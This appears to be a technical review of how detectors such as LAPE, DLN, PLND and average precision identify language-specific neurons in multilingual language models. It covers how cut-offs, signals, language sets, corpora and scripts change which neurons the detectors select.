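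Even if English has the largest PLND set, this would not contradict the LAPE result, because PLND includes neurons that English shares with every other language and LAPE excludes them.

Like LAPE, DLN compares languages, but it finds a smaller gap between English and the rest. The table compares the English set with the average for the other six languages. DLN's figures include multi-language neurons, which are counted once for each of their languages.

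| Model | LAPE, English | LAPE, average of the others | DLN, English | DLN, average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 754 | 264 | 697 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45 | 653 | 227 | 542 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90 | 569 | 334 | 850 |

English has the fewest neurons in all three models with both detectors. The other languages average 6 to 15 times the English count with LAPE but only about 2.5 times with DLN, so most of the gap under LAPE depends on the metric.

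The relative number of English neurons also depends on the model. With LAPE, English has about a seventh as many neurons as the average of the other languages in the largest LLaMA-2, but almost as many as Vietnamese in BLOOM. Still, a difference between models probably does not explain the conflict with PLND, because Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of a LLaMA-2 model that Tang and colleagues also studied. The main cause is probably that PLND does not compare languages.

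In their usual form, average precision and sparse probes select the same number of neurons for every language, so they cannot show whether some languages have more language-specific neurons than others.

### Chinese and Japanese

Estimates of how many neurons Chinese and Japanese share range from almost none to most of the Chinese set:

| Detector and model | Shared neurons | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
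| Average precision, XGLM-564M | 27 of 2,000 in each set | 0.007 |
| LAPE, LLaMA-2 | About 25% | About 0.14 |
| DLN, Llama-3.1-8B | At least 310 of 403 Chinese and 618 Japanese neurons | At least 0.44 |

The DLN figure combines the 232 neurons that only these two languages share and the 78 that they also share with Vietnamese. PLND is missing because Zhao and colleagues did not test Japanese.

Even with a single detector, the overlap between two languages' neuron sets depends on the model. Kojima and colleagues selected 2,000 units per language in every model, so two random sets would share fewer units in larger models. The table gives the number of units shared by their Chinese and Japanese sets, alongside the number expected by chance.

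| Model | Units counted | Shared by Chinese and Japanese | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 221,184 | 27 | 18 |
| XGLM-1.7B | 442,368 | 30 | 9 |
| XGLM-2.9B | 884,736 | 30 | 5 |
| BLOOM-560M | 221,184 | 5 | 18 |
| BLOOM-1b7 | 442,368 | 8 | 9 |
| BLOOM-3B | 691,200 | 11 | 6 |

In XGLM, the number of units shared by Chinese and Japanese hardly changes with model size, but its ratio to chance rises from 1.5 in the smallest model to almost 7 in the largest. In the two smaller BLOOM models, the two languages share no more units than random sets would, possibly because BLOOM's listed training data contains no Japanese. In Llama2-7B, they overlap more than any other pair. The next pair, French and Spanish, shares 34 units, compared with 3 expected by chance. Average precision can therefore detect a link between Chinese and Japanese, but the strength of that link varies between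 models.

Another limitation of these counts is that they treat a unit as shared even if it is at opposite ends of the two languages' rankings, because each set combines the units with the highest and lowest average precision. For example, a unit that is very active on French, moderately active on most other languages and almost inactive on Chinese could be among the top 1,000 for French and the bottom 1,000 for Chinese. It would then count as shared although it responds to the two languages in opposite ways. This might help explain why French and Chinese share 93 units in XGLM-564M, more than any other pair in that model.

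The number of neurons identified can depend heavily on the metric. In Llama-3.1-8B, the revised entropy score of Zhang and colleagues found 107 neurons specific to Chinese and 407 shared only by Chinese and Japanese, while DLN found 27 and 232. Both detectors found far more neurons shared only by the two languages than specific to Chinese.

The revised score and DLN differ much more in how many neurons they treat as shared between languages overall. In this model, 60% of the neurons that the revised score labelled as specific or related belong to more than one language, compared with 18% for DLN. The results for SmolLM3-3B are almost the same, at 62% and 19%. The revised score counts a neuron as shared if it is active often enough in several languages, while DLN requires those languages to be clearly separated from all the others.

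A rule that assigns each LAPE neuron to only one language, like the one the DLN study apparently used, makes the overlap between the languages' neuron sets zero regardless of how the neurons behave.

Whether Chinese and Japanese share unusually many neurons thus seems to depend mainly on the model, while the size of the reported overlap depends heavily on the metric. The three estimates at the start of this comparison differ in both model and metric, so they are not enough to determine exactly how much each contributes.

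The evidence is more consistent for French and Spanish. When Tang and colleagues disabled the French LAPE neurons, performance dropped more in Spanish than in the other languages. The PLND sets for French and Spanish have relatively high overlap, and the two languages are DLN's second-largest language group in Llama-3.1-8B. With average precision, they share 168 units in BLOOM-560M, which is 8.4% of each set and nine times the overlap expected by chance. This exceeds the 5% upper limit Kojima and colleagues give for overlaps between languages. In XGLM-564M, however, French and Spanish share only 57 units.

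### A comparison still to be made

A literature search found no study that runs average precision, sparse probes, PLND and LAPE on the same model. Studies that apply two detectors to one model usually compare the effects of the selected neurons instead of checking which neurons the sets share. Mondal and colleagues made this comparison of effects for LAPE and their percentile method, and Le and Li made it for LAPE and CRANE. CRANE's sets did much more damage than LAPE's, so the two methods' sets must differ in some neurons that matter, but the scores cannot show how many.

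A direct comparison would need only a few steps:

1. Run one model on the same texts in the same languages, and record the activations of every hidden-layer neuron.
2. Score each neuron with all four methods, using one-neuron probes. For PLND, leave out the attention units and count each hidden-layer neuron once.
3. Select the same number of neurons per language from each ranking.
4. Calculate the Jaccard overlap for each pair of detectors and each language, and compare it with the overlap expected by chance within each layer.

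Average precision and one-neuron probes would probably select the most similar sets of neurons, at least among neurons that respond more to the target language, because both use a neuron's average activation to distinguish that language's texts from the rest. PLND's set would probably differ most from the others, because it would also include neurons that contribute strongly in every language.

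## How cut-offs and the choice of signal change the result

Two studies can run the same detector on the same model and report different neurons, because each has to choose its own cut-off and signal. These choices can change the number of neurons reported severalfold and even reverse which languages seem to have the most.

### Three kinds of cut-off

LAPE selects a share of all neurons, usually the 1% with the lowest entropy. The average-precision method selects a fixed number, 2,000 per language. PLND selects every neuron whose score exceeds a fixed threshold.

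A cut-off that selects a fixed percentage of neurons selects more of them in a larger model. One percent is about 3,500 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 that Tang and colleagues studied and about 22,900 in the 70-billion-parameter version. This increase follows from the cut-off, so it is not evidence that the larger model has more language-specific neurons.

A fixed number of neurons, by contrast, becomes a stricter cut-off as models grow. The table shows the default of Kojima and colleagues applied to four of their models.

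| Model | Units counted | 2,000 units as a share | Units in a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 221,184 | 0.90% | 2,212 |
| XGLM-2.9B | 884,736 | 0.23% | 8,847 |
| Llama2-7B | 1,359,872 | 0.15% | 13,599 |
| Llama2-13B | 2,129,920 | 0.09% | 21,299 |

An absolute threshold lets the number of selected neurons vary, but that number depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose 10,000 neurons contribute equally, in unrelated directions, to a layer output of size 1. Each contributes about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. In a second layer with the same output size but 40,000 such neurons, each would contribute about 0.005. A threshold of 0.008 would select every neuron in the first layer and none in the second.

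The scale of activations also differs between models of similar size. According to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, the French neurons that LAPE selects have an average activation on French text of 0.47 in SmolLM3-3B, 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.88 in Qwen3-4B. PLND's score is proportional to the size of a neuron's activations, so a threshold that suits one of these models could be far too strict or too loose for another. In defining PLND, Zhao and colleagues describe the threshold only as "pre-defined".

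A DLN threshold of 0.40 means the same amount of overlap in every model, but the DLN study sets the threshold separately for each model, at the lowest 1% of overlaps. This rule selected 0.8% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7% in SmolLM3-3B.

A cut-off that selects a fixed share or number of neurons returns neurons even if a model has no language-specific ones. If every unit in Llama2-7B ranked Kojima and colleagues' 3,000 texts at random, the method would still select 2,000 units for French, the 1,000 with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. The 1,000th-highest average precision would be about 0.19, barely above the chance level of 0.17. Readers can rule this out if a paper reports the score of the last neuron it accepted, but not from the number of neurons alone.

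### Neuron counts at 1% and 5%

*Language Arithmetics* shows in the most detail how LAPE's sets of neurons grow as the cut-off rises. The study applied LAPE to four models and 21 languages, and selected the 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

The study also separates LAPE's activity threshold into two settings, a "filter rate" for discarding neurons and an "activation threshold" for assigning the rest to languages. Both are set at the usual 95th percentile. Lowering only the activation threshold would assign the same neurons to more languages, and raising it would leave some neurons not assigned to any language.

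The table shows part of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. For each language, the looser set contains the stricter one, so their Jaccard overlap is the smaller count divided by the larger.

| Language | Neurons at 1% | Neurons at 5% | Growth | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 151 | 2.5 times | 0.40 |
| Korean | 556 | 1,484 | 2.7 times | 0.37 |
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 | 3.8 times | 0.26 |
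| French | 269 | 1,786 | 6.6 times | 0.15 |
| Danish | 431 | 3,344 | 7.8 times | 0.13 |
| Maltese | 617 | 5,043 | 8.2 times | 0.12 |

Across all languages, LAPE at 1% and LAPE at 5% have a Jaccard overlap of 0.20, not much higher than the 0.15 between LAPE and DLN. These values alone don't show that the two LAPE cut-offs differ in how many neurons they select, while LAPE and DLN also differ in which ones.

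The uneven growth changes the ranking of languages. Korean has the sixth-largest set at 1% and the second-smallest at 5%, ahead of only English. *Language Arithmetics* concludes from the 1% sets that languages with non-Latin scripts have notably more neurons. At that cut-off, the seven languages with non-Latin scripts average 706 neurons and the fourteen with Latin script average 367. At 5%, the averages are almost equal, at 2,629 and 2,604. In Mistral-Nemo, the ratio between the two groups also falls, from 2.6 to 1.2. The conclusion therefore holds for the neurons with the lowest entropy but not for LAPE neurons in general.

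Sharing between related languages probably explains part of this. A neuron that responds to Danish, Norwegian and Swedish has a higher entropy than one that responds only to Korean, so it tends to enter the selection at a looser cut-off, where it adds to three languages' counts at once. However, the average selected neuron in Llama-3.1-8B belongs to 2.2 languages at 1% and 2.4 at 5%, too small a rise to explain the whole change.

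### Effects on damage, selectivity and steering

Other experiments varied the cut-off and intervened on the neurons it selected. They measured different effects, so their results do not establish a single best cut-off.

| Source | Model | Range | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | LLaMA-2 70B | 0% to 10% of neurons | Damage (rise in perplexity) |
| *Language Arithmetics* | Llama-3.1-8B | 1% to 5% of neurons | Steering (success in changing the output language) |
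| Kojima and colleagues | XGLM, BLOOM and Llama2 | Up to more than 10,000 units at each end of the ranking | Steering (share of texts in the target language) and text quality |
| DLN study | Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B | Lowest 0.2% to 1% of overlaps | Selectivity |
| DLN study | SmolLM3-3B | Lowest 1.5% to 5% of overlaps | Damage and selectivity |

As Tang and colleagues disabled more French neurons, perplexity on French rose considerably, while the effect on other languages, except Spanish, stayed limited. They report similar results for the other languages in their study.

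LAPE's activity filter makes the upper end of this range difficult to interpret. By definition, 5% of neuron-language pairs exceed the 95th percentile. With seven languages, the share of neurons that pass the filter can therefore range from 5%, if each passes in all seven languages, to 35%, if each passes in only one. If the filter stayed the same throughout, a cut-off of 10% would select at least 29% of the neurons that pass, and possibly all of them, in which case entropy would play no part in the selection.

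Larger sets of neurons generally work better for steering, up to a point. *Language Arithmetics* asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in each language, after setting the source language's neurons to zero and adding the target language's average activations to that language's neurons. The model answered in the target language 42.3% of the time with the 1% sets, 52.3% with the 3% sets and 55.4% with the 5% sets. When the averages replaced the activations instead of being added to them, success rose from 35.7% at 1% to 42.8% at 3% and then stopped improving. The best cut-off for steering therefore depends on the intervention as well as on the neurons.

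Kojima and colleagues found a clearer upper limit. When they fixed Spanish neurons in XGLM-564M, the share of output texts in Spanish generally rose until k, the number of neurons fixed at each end of the ranking, reached somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000. Beyond that, text quality fell and the output eventually became meaningless. They measured quality with BLEU and only on texts that the language identifier recognised as Spanish, so the scores leave out the outputs that failed completely.

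They report the same tendency in their other models, although the 10,000 units at each end together make up 9% of XGLM-564M and only 0.9% of Llama2-13B. These experiments show how many units one can hold at fixed values before generation breaks down, but not how many are specific to Spanish, because a unit only weakly related to Spanish could still help push the output towards it.

The DLN study measured selectivity directly and compared the detectors using the same number of neurons at each percentile. DLN had a higher selectivity ratio than LAPE and the revised entropy score at every percentile from 0.2% to 1%, on both Wikipedia and FLORES. All of DLN's ratios fell steadily as the cut-off became looser, as expected if the ranking puts the most selective neurons first.

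Comparing equal numbers of neurons from each detector reduced DLN's advantage over LAPE in Llama-3.1-8B but increased it in SmolLM3-3B. With each detector's usual cut-off, DLN's selectivity on Wikipedia text was 12 times LAPE's in Llama-3.1-8B and 11 times in SmolLM3-3B. With equal numbers, it was 4 to 8 times LAPE's in Llama-3.1-8B and 20 to 32 times in SmolLM3-3B. The equal-number comparison also includes DLN's multi-language neurons, so the number of neurons is not the only difference between the two comparisons. Still, the results show that a single ratio at default settings is a poor summary of how much better one detector is than another.

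The extended test on SmolLM3-3B used looser cut-offs on Wikipedia text:

| Percentile | Neurons | On-target damage (nats) | Off-target damage (nats) | DLN selectivity | LAPE selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3,885 | 0.403 | 0.003 | 146 | 10.3 |
| 3% | 7,336 | 0.322 | 0.004 | 89 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 12,444 | 0.294 | 0.004 | 69 | 8.1 |

The study averages damage over groups of languages, giving each group equal weight. Average damage falls as the number of neurons grows because the looser cut-off admits more three-language groups (33 at 5%, compared with 13 at 1.5%), and patching their neurons does little damage.

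For single-language neurons alone, damage rose from 1.47 to 1.64 nats over the same range. The full selection more than tripled in size, so the neurons added by the looser cut-offs contributed little on average. The study concludes that the choice of percentile is not important for its results. This is true of DLN's lead over LAPE, but DLN's own selectivity halved, and the selected neurons changed substantially, with the 1% selection making up only 22% of the 5% selection.

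### Zero as a cut-off

LAPE also uses a cut-off of zero, counting a neuron as active when its activation is positive. This is a natural choice with ReLU, where inactive neurons have an activation of exactly zero. With SiLU, a neuron counts as active at 0.01 but not at −0.01, although the two values are almost identical.

A small change to this cut-off can greatly change the score. Suppose a neuron's activation is above 0 on 60% of French tokens and 55% of Spanish ones, but above 0.1 on 30% of French tokens and 5% of Spanish ones. With a cut-off of 0, the entropy is 0.69 nats, almost the maximum for two languages, and the neuron looks general. With a cut-off of 0.1, the entropy is only 0.41 nats.

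Zero is also a stricter cut-off in the middle layers, where gate activations are positive less often than in the early and late layers. Mondal and colleagues' percentile signal sets a separate cut-off for each neuron, but someone still has to choose the percentile.

DLN replaces this single cut-off with a histogram, so it has to choose the number of bins. The DLN study tested this choice by measuring membership. In Llama-3.1-8B, it compared single-language sets from different bin counts with the set from the usual 400 bins:

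| Bins | Threshold for the lowest 1% | Neurons selected | Jaccard overlap with the 400-bin set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.423 | 3,116 | 0.919 |
| 50 | 0.402 | 2,983 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.401 | 2,975 | 0.998 |
| 800 | 0.400 | 2,973 | 0.999 |

The selected neurons are almost the same with anywhere from 50 to 800 bins. With 10 bins, the selection changes slightly because wide bins blur the small differences near zero that distinguish many English neurons.

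The relative cut-off contributes to this stability. Merging bins can raise an overlap coefficient but never lower it, and the relative threshold rises with the coefficients. With a fixed threshold of 0.40, the 10-bin version would have selected fewer neurons than the 400-bin version.

### Gate activation or gate-up product

In a gated block, LAPE and DLN normally use the gate activation aⱼ. PLND and the method of Armstrong and colleagues use the gate-up product, zⱼ = aⱼuⱼ, which also includes the linear factor uⱼ.

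A neuron can count as language-specific by one signal but not by the other. If a neuron's gate activation is 0.5 in both French and Spanish, but its linear factor is +2 in French and −2 in Spanish, the product is +1 in French and −1 in Spanish. The neuron then adds opposite vectors in the two languages, and a detector that reads only the gate would miss the difference. The gate may also differ between languages while the linear factor stays near zero, so the neuron contributes almost nothing in either.

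The signs of the two signals also behave differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate activation is positive on about 25% of tokens on average, and in SmolLM3-3B on about 29%. The product is positive on 50% of tokens, to within 0.2 percentage points, in every layer of both models. If the gate is positive with probability p, the linear factor is positive with probability q, and the two are independent, the product is positive with probability

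pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With q = 0.5, the probability that the product is positive is 0.5 whatever the value of p. For example, a neuron's gate could be positive on 60% of French tokens and 5% of Spanish ones, but its product would be positive half the time in both languages, so the entropy would be at its maximum.

Counting positive products has a further problem. Reversing the signs of a neuron's column in W_up and its row in W_down leaves the block's output unchanged, because the two reversals cancel, but it turns every positive product into a negative one. Suppose the product is positive on 95% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of six other languages. The entropy is 0.98 nats, low enough to suggest a French neuron. After the reversal, the percentages are 5% for French and 95% for each of the others, and the entropy is 1.83, close to the maximum of 1.95. LAPE would give very different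 scores to two neurons that do exactly the same thing. The reversal does not change overlap coefficients or PLND's scores.

This symmetry also makes positive and negative products equally common across a whole layer, even if individual neurons have mostly positive or mostly negative products. The 50% layer average alone therefore doesn't prove that the sign contains no information about language.

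Repeating the selection with the product as the signal gives better evidence. The DLN study did this for three detectors and measured selectivity under mean-patching. The table shows the ratios on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Signal for selection | Signal patched | LAPE | Revised entropy score | DLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gate | Gate | 22.8 | 126.0 | 273.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Product | Gate | 4.5 | 13.3 | 193.9 |
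| Llama-3.1-8B | Product | Product | 3.9 | 9.9 | 97.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Gate | Gate | 28.2 | 89.5 | 296.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Product | Gate | 7.4 | 8.8 | 187.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Product | Product | 5.3 | 9.2 | 57.4 |

When only the signal used for selection changed, LAPE lost 74% to 80% of its selectivity and the revised score lost about 90%. DLN lost 29% in Llama-3.1-8B and 37% in SmolLM3-3B. On FLORES, DLN lost more, 50% and 41%, while the two entropy scores lost 77% to 94%.

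Patching the product as well lowered DLN's selectivity further. The study explains that a neuron's average product varies about four times less between languages than its average gate activation, so mean-patching makes a smaller change. In SmolLM3-3B, DLN lost another 69% of its selectivity at this step and LAPE lost 28%, while the revised score gained slightly, so the table does not support the study's description of this penalty as uniform across the detectors. DLN still had by far the highest selectivity.

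These results show that entropy scores depend heavily on the gate signal and DLN depends on it less. They do not establish which signal finds the neurons that matter most. The study reports selectivity ratios for the product-based sets, but not the underlying damage measurements or how many neurons those sets share with the gate-based ones.

### What to report

Someone trying to reproduce a neuron set needs more than the name of the detector and a percentage. "LAPE at 1%", for example, leaves open whether the filter comes before or after the cut. A paper should state at least the following, along with its languages and texts:

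- the exact model version, the units it counts as neurons and their total number
- the signal, including whether it is the gate activation or the product, and whether the score uses individual tokens or averages over texts
- the value above which a neuron counts as active, or the range and number of bins in a histogram
- every cut-off as both a rule and a number, such as "the lowest 1% of overlaps, or 0.400 in this model", and the order in which the detector applies them
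- the rule that assigns neurons to languages, the count for each language and the number of distinct neurons overall

The most useful addition would be a list of the identified neurons. Tang and colleagues released theirs with their code. Releasing the scores of all neurons, including those that missed the cut-off, would be even better, because other researchers could then apply a different cut-off without rerunning the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, each metric would produce 458,752 scores, which take up less than two megabytes. For LAPE, researchers would also need each neuron's activation probability in every language to change the activity filter and the assignment rule.

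## How the choice of languages, text and script changes the result

Even with the same cut-off and signal, the same detector can return different neurons for Indonesian depending on the other languages in the comparison, the texts used and the script they are written in.

### Adding one language

Suppose a neuron is active on 80% of tokens in Indonesian and in Malay, a close relative, and on none in any other language. Tang and colleagues included Indonesian but not Malay in their set of seven languages. The table shows how adding Malay changes the neuron's scores, with 500 texts per language for average precision (AP).

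| Detector | Seven languages, without Malay | Eight languages, with Malay |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE | Entropy 0 | Entropy ln 2, or 0.69 |
| AP for Indonesian | 1.00 | About 0.50 |
| DLN | Single-language neuron (Indonesian) | Multi-language neuron (Indonesian and Malay) |
| PLND | Importance for Indonesian | The same |

The new language does not change the neuron itself. DLN handles the new language best because it keeps the neuron and corrects its label. PLND is unaffected only because it never compares languages.

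The AP of 0.50 assumes that the neuron ranks Indonesian and Malay texts in random order. If every Malay text ranks just below the Indonesian ones, AP stays at 1.00. If every Malay text ranks just above them, the k-th Indonesian text has rank 500 + k, and

AP = (1/500) Σₖ k / (500 + k) ≈ 1 − ln 2 = 0.31

A tiny difference between two negligibly different averages can therefore move the score from 1.00 to 0.31.

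Adding unrelated languages also changes a neuron's entropy if the neuron has some background activity in them. A neuron that is active on 60% of tokens in one language and 5% in each of the others has an entropy of 1.23 nats with seven languages and 2.34 with eighteen. Dividing by the maximum entropy does not remove this effect, since the score still rises from 63% to 81%.

Real models show the same problem with closely related languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* included Indonesian and Malay among its 18 languages. It gave three small models factual sentences in Indonesian, fixed another language's LAPE neurons at high values, and counted how often the answer in that language became more likely relative to the Indonesian answer. This happened in at least 92% of cases for each of the other 13 languages tested. For Malay, it happened in 48%, 57% and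 86% of cases, depending on the model, and an intervention with no consistent direction would give 50%. The paper attributes the lower Malay rates to the similarity of the two languages.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* had similar trouble with C# and Java, which resemble several of the other programming languages in its set. In CodeLlama 7B, disabling a language's neurons harmed that language clearly more than the others only in the case of English, the one language in the set that was not a programming language.

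The language set can also change the number of neurons selected per language. In Llama-3.1-8B, a 1% cut-off selects about 4,587 neurons regardless of the number of languages, so adding languages tends to leave fewer for each.

### Scoring one language at a time

Mondal and colleagues object to LAPE because its scores depend on which languages are included, and they propose scoring each language separately. Their rule ranks neurons by the share of their activations in a language that exceed a 90th percentile, then selects the same number of top-ranked neurons for every language.

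The published formula can't do this as written, because it takes the percentile from the same neuron's activations in the same language. By definition, about 10% of those activations exceed it, so every neuron would score about 0.10. The paper's text refers to the "overall activation distribution". If that means one percentile computed over many neurons together, the scores would differ and the ranking would make sense.

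On that reading, adding Malay leaves a neuron's Indonesian score unchanged, but only because the rule doesn't compare activations across languages. A neuron with high activations in every language would rank near the top for all of them, so "specific to Indonesian" would mean only "very active on Indonesian".

Mondal and colleagues describe the neurons chosen by LAPE and by their own rule as "largely disjoint", citing plots of how many neurons each method selects in each layer. Such plots can set an upper limit on the overlap. For example, if one method selects 100 neurons in a layer and the other selects 5, they share at most 5 in that layer. But two sets with identical layer counts could share all their neurons or none, and the paper does not count the shared neurons.

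The researchers also ran the two methods on different languages. They ran LAPE once on the seven languages Tang and colleagues used and once on English and nine South Asian languages, and they ran their own rule on English, Vietnamese, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. English is the only language in both LAPE runs, so comparing the two sets of English neurons would have measured the dependence on language choice that they object to, but they do not report this.

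### Interventions and fine-tuning

Mondal and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether language-specific neurons can help a model apply what it learned from English examples to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English data for XNLI (logical relations between sentences) and XQuAD (reading comprehension). They then tested the models in other languages while replacing the activations of the target language's neurons with a fixed statistic, such as the average or a percentile.

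On XNLI, no replacement raised accuracy by more than 0.6 points, and some lowered it severely. On XQuAD, the results depended on the detector, but not in a consistent direction. With average activations as replacements, LAPE's Chinese neurons reduced Llama's exact-match score from 56 to 10, while those from the percentile rule raised it to 61. For Vietnamese in Mistral Nemo, LAPE's neurons raised the score from 39 to 42, while those from the percentile rule lowered it to 11.

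The low percentiles are hard to interpret. The paper gives a 10th percentile of about −0.68 for English activations in Llama 3.1, but the output of SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so the statistics must come from before the activation function. If the researchers inserted them after SiLU, some of the damage would come from values that the model never produces.

In the fine-tuning tests, the researchers used LoRA to train only the English neurons, only the target-language neurons, or both. LoRA learns a small correction to a weight matrix instead of changing all its entries. The table shows XNLI accuracy for Llama 3.1, without any intervention at test time.

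| Feed-forward neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| LAPE, English | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| LAPE, target language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| LAPE, both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
| Percentile rule, target language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.9 |
| Random | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

Training language-specific neurons made no more difference than training random ones. Mondal and colleagues conclude that these neurons do not help with transfer between languages, and suggest that the neurons also have functions unrelated to language.

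The fine-tuning tests show that this method of transfer failed, but they are weak evidence about whether either detector found the right neurons for Vietnamese. All the training examples were in English, and a neuron that is nearly inactive on English contributes little to the model's errors there, so training hardly changes it. The researchers also trained the attention layers and the classification head in every condition, which could hide a small effect.

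### How much text, and from where

The main studies differ in the amount of text by a factor of up to several thousand:

| Study | Source of text | Amount per language | Aligned translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Wikipedia | 100 million tokens | No |
| Mondal and colleagues | Wikipedia | 100 million tokens | No |
| DLN study | Wikipedia | 100,000 tokens | No |
| Zhao and colleagues (PLND) | Web pages from the OSCAR corpus | 20,000 to 180,000 texts | No |
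| Kojima and colleagues (AP) | Half PAWS-X (paraphrases), half FLORES-200 (translations) | 500 texts | Not stated |
| *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* | FLORES-200 | 30,000 words | Yes |

A sample of 100,000 tokens may be enough to estimate activation probabilities for most purposes. If tokens were independent, the standard error of a probability near 0.5 would be √(0.25 / 100,000), or 0.16 percentage points. Tokens from the same article are not independent, so the real error is larger. The sample contains only about 195 passages of 512 tokens each. If a neuron's activity varies between passages with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error is 10/√195, or 0.7 points. With 100 million tokens, it would be 0.02 points. The smaller sample should mainly misclassify neurons that are already close to a cut-off.

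For the PLND method of Zhao and colleagues, a larger corpus also makes selection stricter, because a neuron has to pass on every document.

More text from the same source reduces random error, but it does not remove systematic differences between the languages' texts.

### What can pass for language

Genre is one such difference. Suppose a neuron responds to short encyclopedia entries about places. It is active on 80% of the tokens in such entries and 0.5% of other tokens, in every language. Now suppose that these entries make up 70% of the Indonesian sample and 1% of the samples in six other languages. The activation probabilities are then

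Indonesian: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.005 = 0.56

Each other language: 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.013

The neuron for place entries has an entropy of 0.59 nats, lower than the 0.69 of the neuron shared by Indonesian and Malay. LAPE would therefore rank it as more language-specific than a neuron that really responds to the two languages. The imbalance in this example is deliberately extreme, but smaller ones push scores in the same direction. Topics can mislead a detector in the same way.

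Mixing datasets can create this problem even when each dataset contains translations. In one experiment, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* combined XNLI, PAWS-X and FLORES+, an extension of FLORES-200. XNLI supplied Hindi but not Japanese, and PAWS-X supplied Japanese but not Hindi. A neuron that responds to the style of PAWS-X could therefore seem to respond more to Japanese than to Hindi.

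Sentence-aligned text removes differences in topic and most differences in genre. On such text, the neuron for place entries would have about the same activation probability in all seven languages, so its entropy would be close to the maximum.

Alignment does not remove differences in how a model splits words into tokens. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of tokens that continue a word and on no others. If such tokens make up 15% of the English text and 65% of its translation into another language, its activation probabilities are about 0.14 and 0.59. The neuron would pass LAPE's activity filter only for the second language, although it responds to split words in both.

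Token count can also affect AP. A neuron with an activation of 30 on the first token of any text and 0 on the rest averages 2.5 on a sentence of 12 tokens but only 1.1 on a translation of 27. Its average would rank the first language's sentences higher because they have fewer tokens. Leaving out the first token would fix this case, and averaging over words instead of tokens would help with differences in token count more generally.

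However, aligned corpora are much smaller than Wikipedia and cover fewer kinds of text, so a neuron that matters mainly in conversation or fiction might not show up. A sensible compromise would be to select neurons using a large corpus, then check whether they still separate the languages in aligned text.

### Damage on new text is not stability

A literature search found no study that runs one detector on two separate corpora and reports how many neurons the resulting sets share.

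*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selected neurons once, on a Wikipedia snapshot from November 2023, then measured the damage from patching them on FLORES+ and on text from a June 2023 snapshot. For DLN's single-language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the selectivity ratio was 274 on Wikipedia and 641 on FLORES+, so the effect of the chosen neurons carries over to new text. The paper did not test whether DLN would select the same neurons if it were run on FLORES+. It might select many different ones, perhaps with a similar effect, because several neurons can carry the same information.

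Measuring stability would take three runs of the same detector, two on separate halves of one corpus and one on a different corpus. The Jaccard overlap between the neuron sets from the two halves would show how much membership changes by chance. Any further drop in overlap with the set from the other corpus would come from the kind of text.

### The same language in another script

The closest available experiment changed the script instead of the corpus. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* used aligned FLORES+ sentences in eleven languages: Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, English and Spanish. The researchers used software to convert the non-Latin scripts to Latin letters, once with diacritics and once without. They ran LAPE separately on the native text and each romanised version, with the usual 1% cut-off and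 95th-percentile filter.

Romanising a language's text changed the selected neurons a great deal. The Jaccard overlap between the native and romanised sets was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, which for sets of equal size means they shared about 20% and 40% of their neurons. Even the sets for text with and without diacritics had limited overlap. The romanised sets shared almost nothing with the English set, so the model was not simply processing romanised text as English.

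For comparison, the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the script and vocabulary but destroys the grammar. The neuron sets found with the shuffled text had an overlap of about 0.60 with the original sets, or 75% of each set if the sets are equal in size. Many of the neurons LAPE selects therefore seem to depend much more on characters and words than on word order.

One explanation is that the models simply do not understand romanised text. To test this, the researchers had them translate both versions into English and scored the results with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference translation. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B:

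| Language | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The paper concludes that poor understanding does not explain the low overlap. This is convincing for Russian and fairly convincing for Bulgarian. But the model understands little of the romanised Urdu or Japanese, so for those languages the neurons could equally be missing because the text is unfamiliar or because they respond more strongly to one script.

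Romanisation can also change which neurons LAPE assigns to English, even though it barely changes English text. For example, a neuron that responds to Latin letters in any language would be active only on English and Spanish in the native text. Its entropy would be 0.69 nats, and LAPE might assign it to both languages. On romanised text, the neuron would be active in all eleven languages, its entropy would rise to ln 11, or 2.40 nats, and LAPE would discard it.

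The study's results suggest that this happened, because LAPE selected one group of English neurons only in the native-script run. Romanisation should barely affect English sentences, so these neurons probably dropped out because the other languages' texts had changed. This is the clearest sign in a real model that the neurons LAPE selects for a language depend on the other languages in the comparison.

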